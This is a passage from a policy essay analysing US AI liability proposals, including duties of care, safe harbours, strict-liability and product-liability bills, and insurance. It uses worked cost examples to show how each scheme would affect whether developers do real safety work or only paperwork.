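
The draft Great American AI Act would extend audits to the whole country. It would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans and submit to third-party audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. IAPP reports that penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, a single violation lasting three weeks would cost more than the $20 million of real work in the example. But a developer whose plan never promised that work could skip it without penalty.

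### Duties of care and safe harbours

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. In judging whether a developer had done so, courts would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with rivals' protocols, and how rigorously it investigated risks. Those factors would have given a court good reason to look beyond Filer's minutes, but the court would still have needed experts to say whether Filer's investigation was rigorous.

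In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a federal duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company can document a goal whether or not it achieves it. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

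The draft would also let the government block a release, subject to a challenge in court. This could fix the problem of the test that finishes the evening before launch, because someone outside the company could act on a bad result. Stan reports that the negotiators disagree about who should run the tests. If the developer runs them, it has a strong reason to choose easy ones.

A safe harbour protects a developer from liability if it meets stated conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444 as introduced in February, sets undemanding ones. It would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer published a safety protocol and a transparency report and didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that these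 harms include at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage.

The exception for recklessness could also discourage testing, since a developer that never looked for a flaw would be hard to call reckless.

Other safe harbours depend on someone outside the company. Under a 2025 version of California's SB 813, private organisations approved by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models, and certification would have been a defence to claims for injury or property damage. The certifier would in effect have replaced the jury, which could be an improvement because a certifier could employ specialists and examine a model before anyone was hurt.

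The table uses the earlier example of a developer for which paperwork costs $2 million and real work costs $20 million. It assumes that a certifier always approves real work and catches half of the developers that have only paperwork.

| Developer's total expected cost, $ million | Paperwork only | Paperwork and real work |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous court, no safe harbour | 12 | 24 |
| Immunity for publishing a safety policy | 2 | 22 |
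| Immunity for a certificate, and the credulous court hears the other cases | 7 | 22 |
| Immunity for a certificate, and developers without one lose nine times in ten | 24.5 | 22 |

A certificate does little good if a developer that fails to get one can still persuade a credulous jury with its paperwork. Even with a perfect certifier, paperwork alone would cost the developer only $12 million. If courts treated the lack of a certificate as strong evidence of carelessness, real work would be cheaper than paperwork alone once the certifier caught 45% of the developers that did only paperwork. The developer would still gain nothing by reducing the risk further.

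There is some evidence from medicine on how safe harbours work. In the 1990s, Maine let doctors in four specialties defend themselves by showing they had followed official guidelines. Doctors hardly ever used the defence, and the scheme had no measurable effect on claims or premiums. In a later study of 266 Oregon malpractice claims, Allen Kachalia and colleagues estimated that a similar rule would have changed the outcome in about 1% of them. They thought the rule might do more good by encouraging doctors to follow guidelines that prevent injuries.

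That benefit depends on guidelines that work. A medical guideline can draw on trials with thousands of patients, while AI safety still lacks agreed measures. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some states have nevertheless proposed safe harbours for companies that follow NIST's risk framework. A safe harbour for one well-tested repair, such as a safeguard for long conversations, would be easier to justify than one for following a general framework.

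Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming. This removes some of the penalty for knowledge that Wagner described. But the defence applies only to enforcement by the state, so a bad test result could still help an injured person who sues the developer under ordinary tort law.

Kierans and colleagues suggest a different reward, a cap on liability for developers that obtain a federal safety certificate. They base this on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the American nuclear industry pays after an accident. But a cap gives a rich developer the same incentives as one that can't pay more than the capped amount. If the law capped liability at $5 billion in Ramakrishnan's example, even a developer that could pay for the whole $200 billion catastrophe would choose the basic safety regime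 under strict liability. The certifier would have to require the comprehensive regime to replace the incentive the cap removed.

### Bills that expand liability

The Trump administration has been reluctant to create new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better. She also points out that few precedents establish how careful an AI developer has to be. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that Congress and the states can't rely on the law as it stands.

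The strictest proposal is the model bill described earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). A developer whose AI model causes a catastrophe has to pay "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent", and can't defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. If several developers contributed to the model, they split the damages according to how much each one's work contributed to the harm, so extensive safety documentation wouldn't reduce a developer's share.

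The bill makes an exception for developers that publish their models' weights. They are liable for five years, but only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes. Such files could therefore matter in court again, because a developer could use reassuring test results to argue that a catastrophe was not reasonably foreseeable.

The 100-death threshold creates another difficulty. The bill adds up deaths from all of a developer's models over any twelve months, so it could cover a chatbot that contributes to many separate suicides. A family suing over one suicide would have to prove that the developer's models had caused at least 99 other deaths. A developer expecting 120 deaths a year would have a very strong incentive to prevent 21 of them, but only the ordinary rules would then apply to the other 99.

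The Future of Life Institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would classify frontier models as products and list factors for deciding whether a model is defective. The bill would make it easier to sue over smaller harms, but the parties would again have to argue about the model's design.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a federal product liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. The legal blog Drug & Device Law (2025) lists four kinds of claim it would allow: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defect that makes the system unreasonably dangerous. A developer could defend against the negligence claims by proving it took care. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would override state law only where the two conflict,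 so states could keep stronger protections.

The warranty claim could discourage empty assurances. An express warranty is a specific promise about a product, and a seller who breaks it can be liable even after taking care. If a developer advertised that its chatbot always ends conversations about suicide, a single transcript might prove the promise false. But a developer could avoid this liability by making vaguer statements, just as it could write a vaguer safety framework.

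In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's AI agents harm them. Easier lawsuits would give developers more reason to reduce harm, but they would also make convincing safety documentation more valuable if the final text allowed proof of care as a defence.

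Hawley has also introduced a narrower bill with Senator Chris Murphy. According to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), the bill would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with criminal as well as civil penalties. Criminal penalties could matter to executives whose company can't pay for all the harm it might cause. They could also make executives more reluctant to learn about a danger if a conviction depended on what they knew.

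### Insurance

Liability insurance can reward safety work even if nobody is ever hurt. In a talk summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil proposed combining strict liability with compulsory insurance. A developer would need more cover as its models gained more dangerous abilities.

Suppose the developer in the $1 billion example has to buy full cover. Before overheads and profit, an insurer that could measure the risk accurately would charge $50 million without the real work and $20 million with it. The work would save $30 million in premiums, the same as it saves an uninsured developer under strict liability. The developer would see that saving on its next bill, which might persuade a manager who doesn't expect a disaster.

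Insurers can price common injuries from past claims. If Filer's chatbot injures ten users and Mender's injures two, the insurer can charge Filer more next year without reading either company's minutes. Past claims reveal much less about rare disasters. Suppose an insurer thinks a developer is equally likely to have a 5% or a 2% annual risk of catastrophe. After ten years without a catastrophe, the insurer should be only 58% confident that the risk is 2%.

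The insurer therefore has to look at the developer's precautions. This can work well when a precaution is easy to check. In the 1980s, some American malpractice insurers gave discounts to anaesthetists who agreed to use monitors that warn when a patient isn't getting enough oxygen. An inspector can see whether an operating theatre has the monitor, and the monitor does the same job in every hospital. Few alignment methods are as easy to inspect or as well understood.

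Insurers may fall back on questionnaires, as they often do when insuring against cyberattacks. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued an electronics company, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack on the company. The company had said on its application that it required both a password and a second proof of identity for access to important systems. Travelers alleged that the company used this protection only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, which left the company without cover for the attack.

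That threat discourages false answers, but it doesn't help when the questions are poor. If an insurer asks whether a developer red-teams its models, Filer can truthfully answer yes after hiring experts for two days. Strict liability makes Filer's file useless as a defence in court, but Filer could still use it to get a cheaper policy. If Filer spent $2 million on paperwork that persuaded the insurer the risk was 2% instead of 5%, the insurer would cut the premium by $30 million, though the paperwork would have prevented no harm.

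Insurers can protect themselves by making the developer pay part of any loss. But if insurers couldn't tell real work from paperwork at all, the $20 million of real work would be worth doing only if the developer bore more than two thirds of the loss.

An insurer has a much stronger reason than a juror to find out the truth. It expects to lose $30 million each time Filer fools it, so it could afford to hire its own testers and could insist on access to the model. It could also compare several developers and change its questions after every claim. Competition might weaken these checks if a developer could move to an insurer that asked for less.

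If the amount of cover depended on a model's dangerous abilities, a developer would be similarly tempted to test for them half-heartedly, report finding little and buy less insurance. Outside testers would need to be able to try as hard to find those abilities as a determined criminal would.

Insurers also can't cover unlimited losses. Since January 2026, new standard policy wording has let American insurers exclude generative AI harm from general business cover. The Future of Life Institute argues that the possible harm is too large for any insurer to absorb, and gives this as a reason for strict liability. Its model bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance.

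Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer would need about $32.5 billion of cover before strict liability made the comprehensive safety regime worth its cost. That is roughly twice the $16 billion or so available under the Price-Anderson system for an accident at an American nuclear plant. With $10 billion of cover and accurate premiums, the developer would move from the basic regime to the advanced one but still find the comprehensive regime too expensive. Weil would rely on punitive damages for risks that insurance can't cover.
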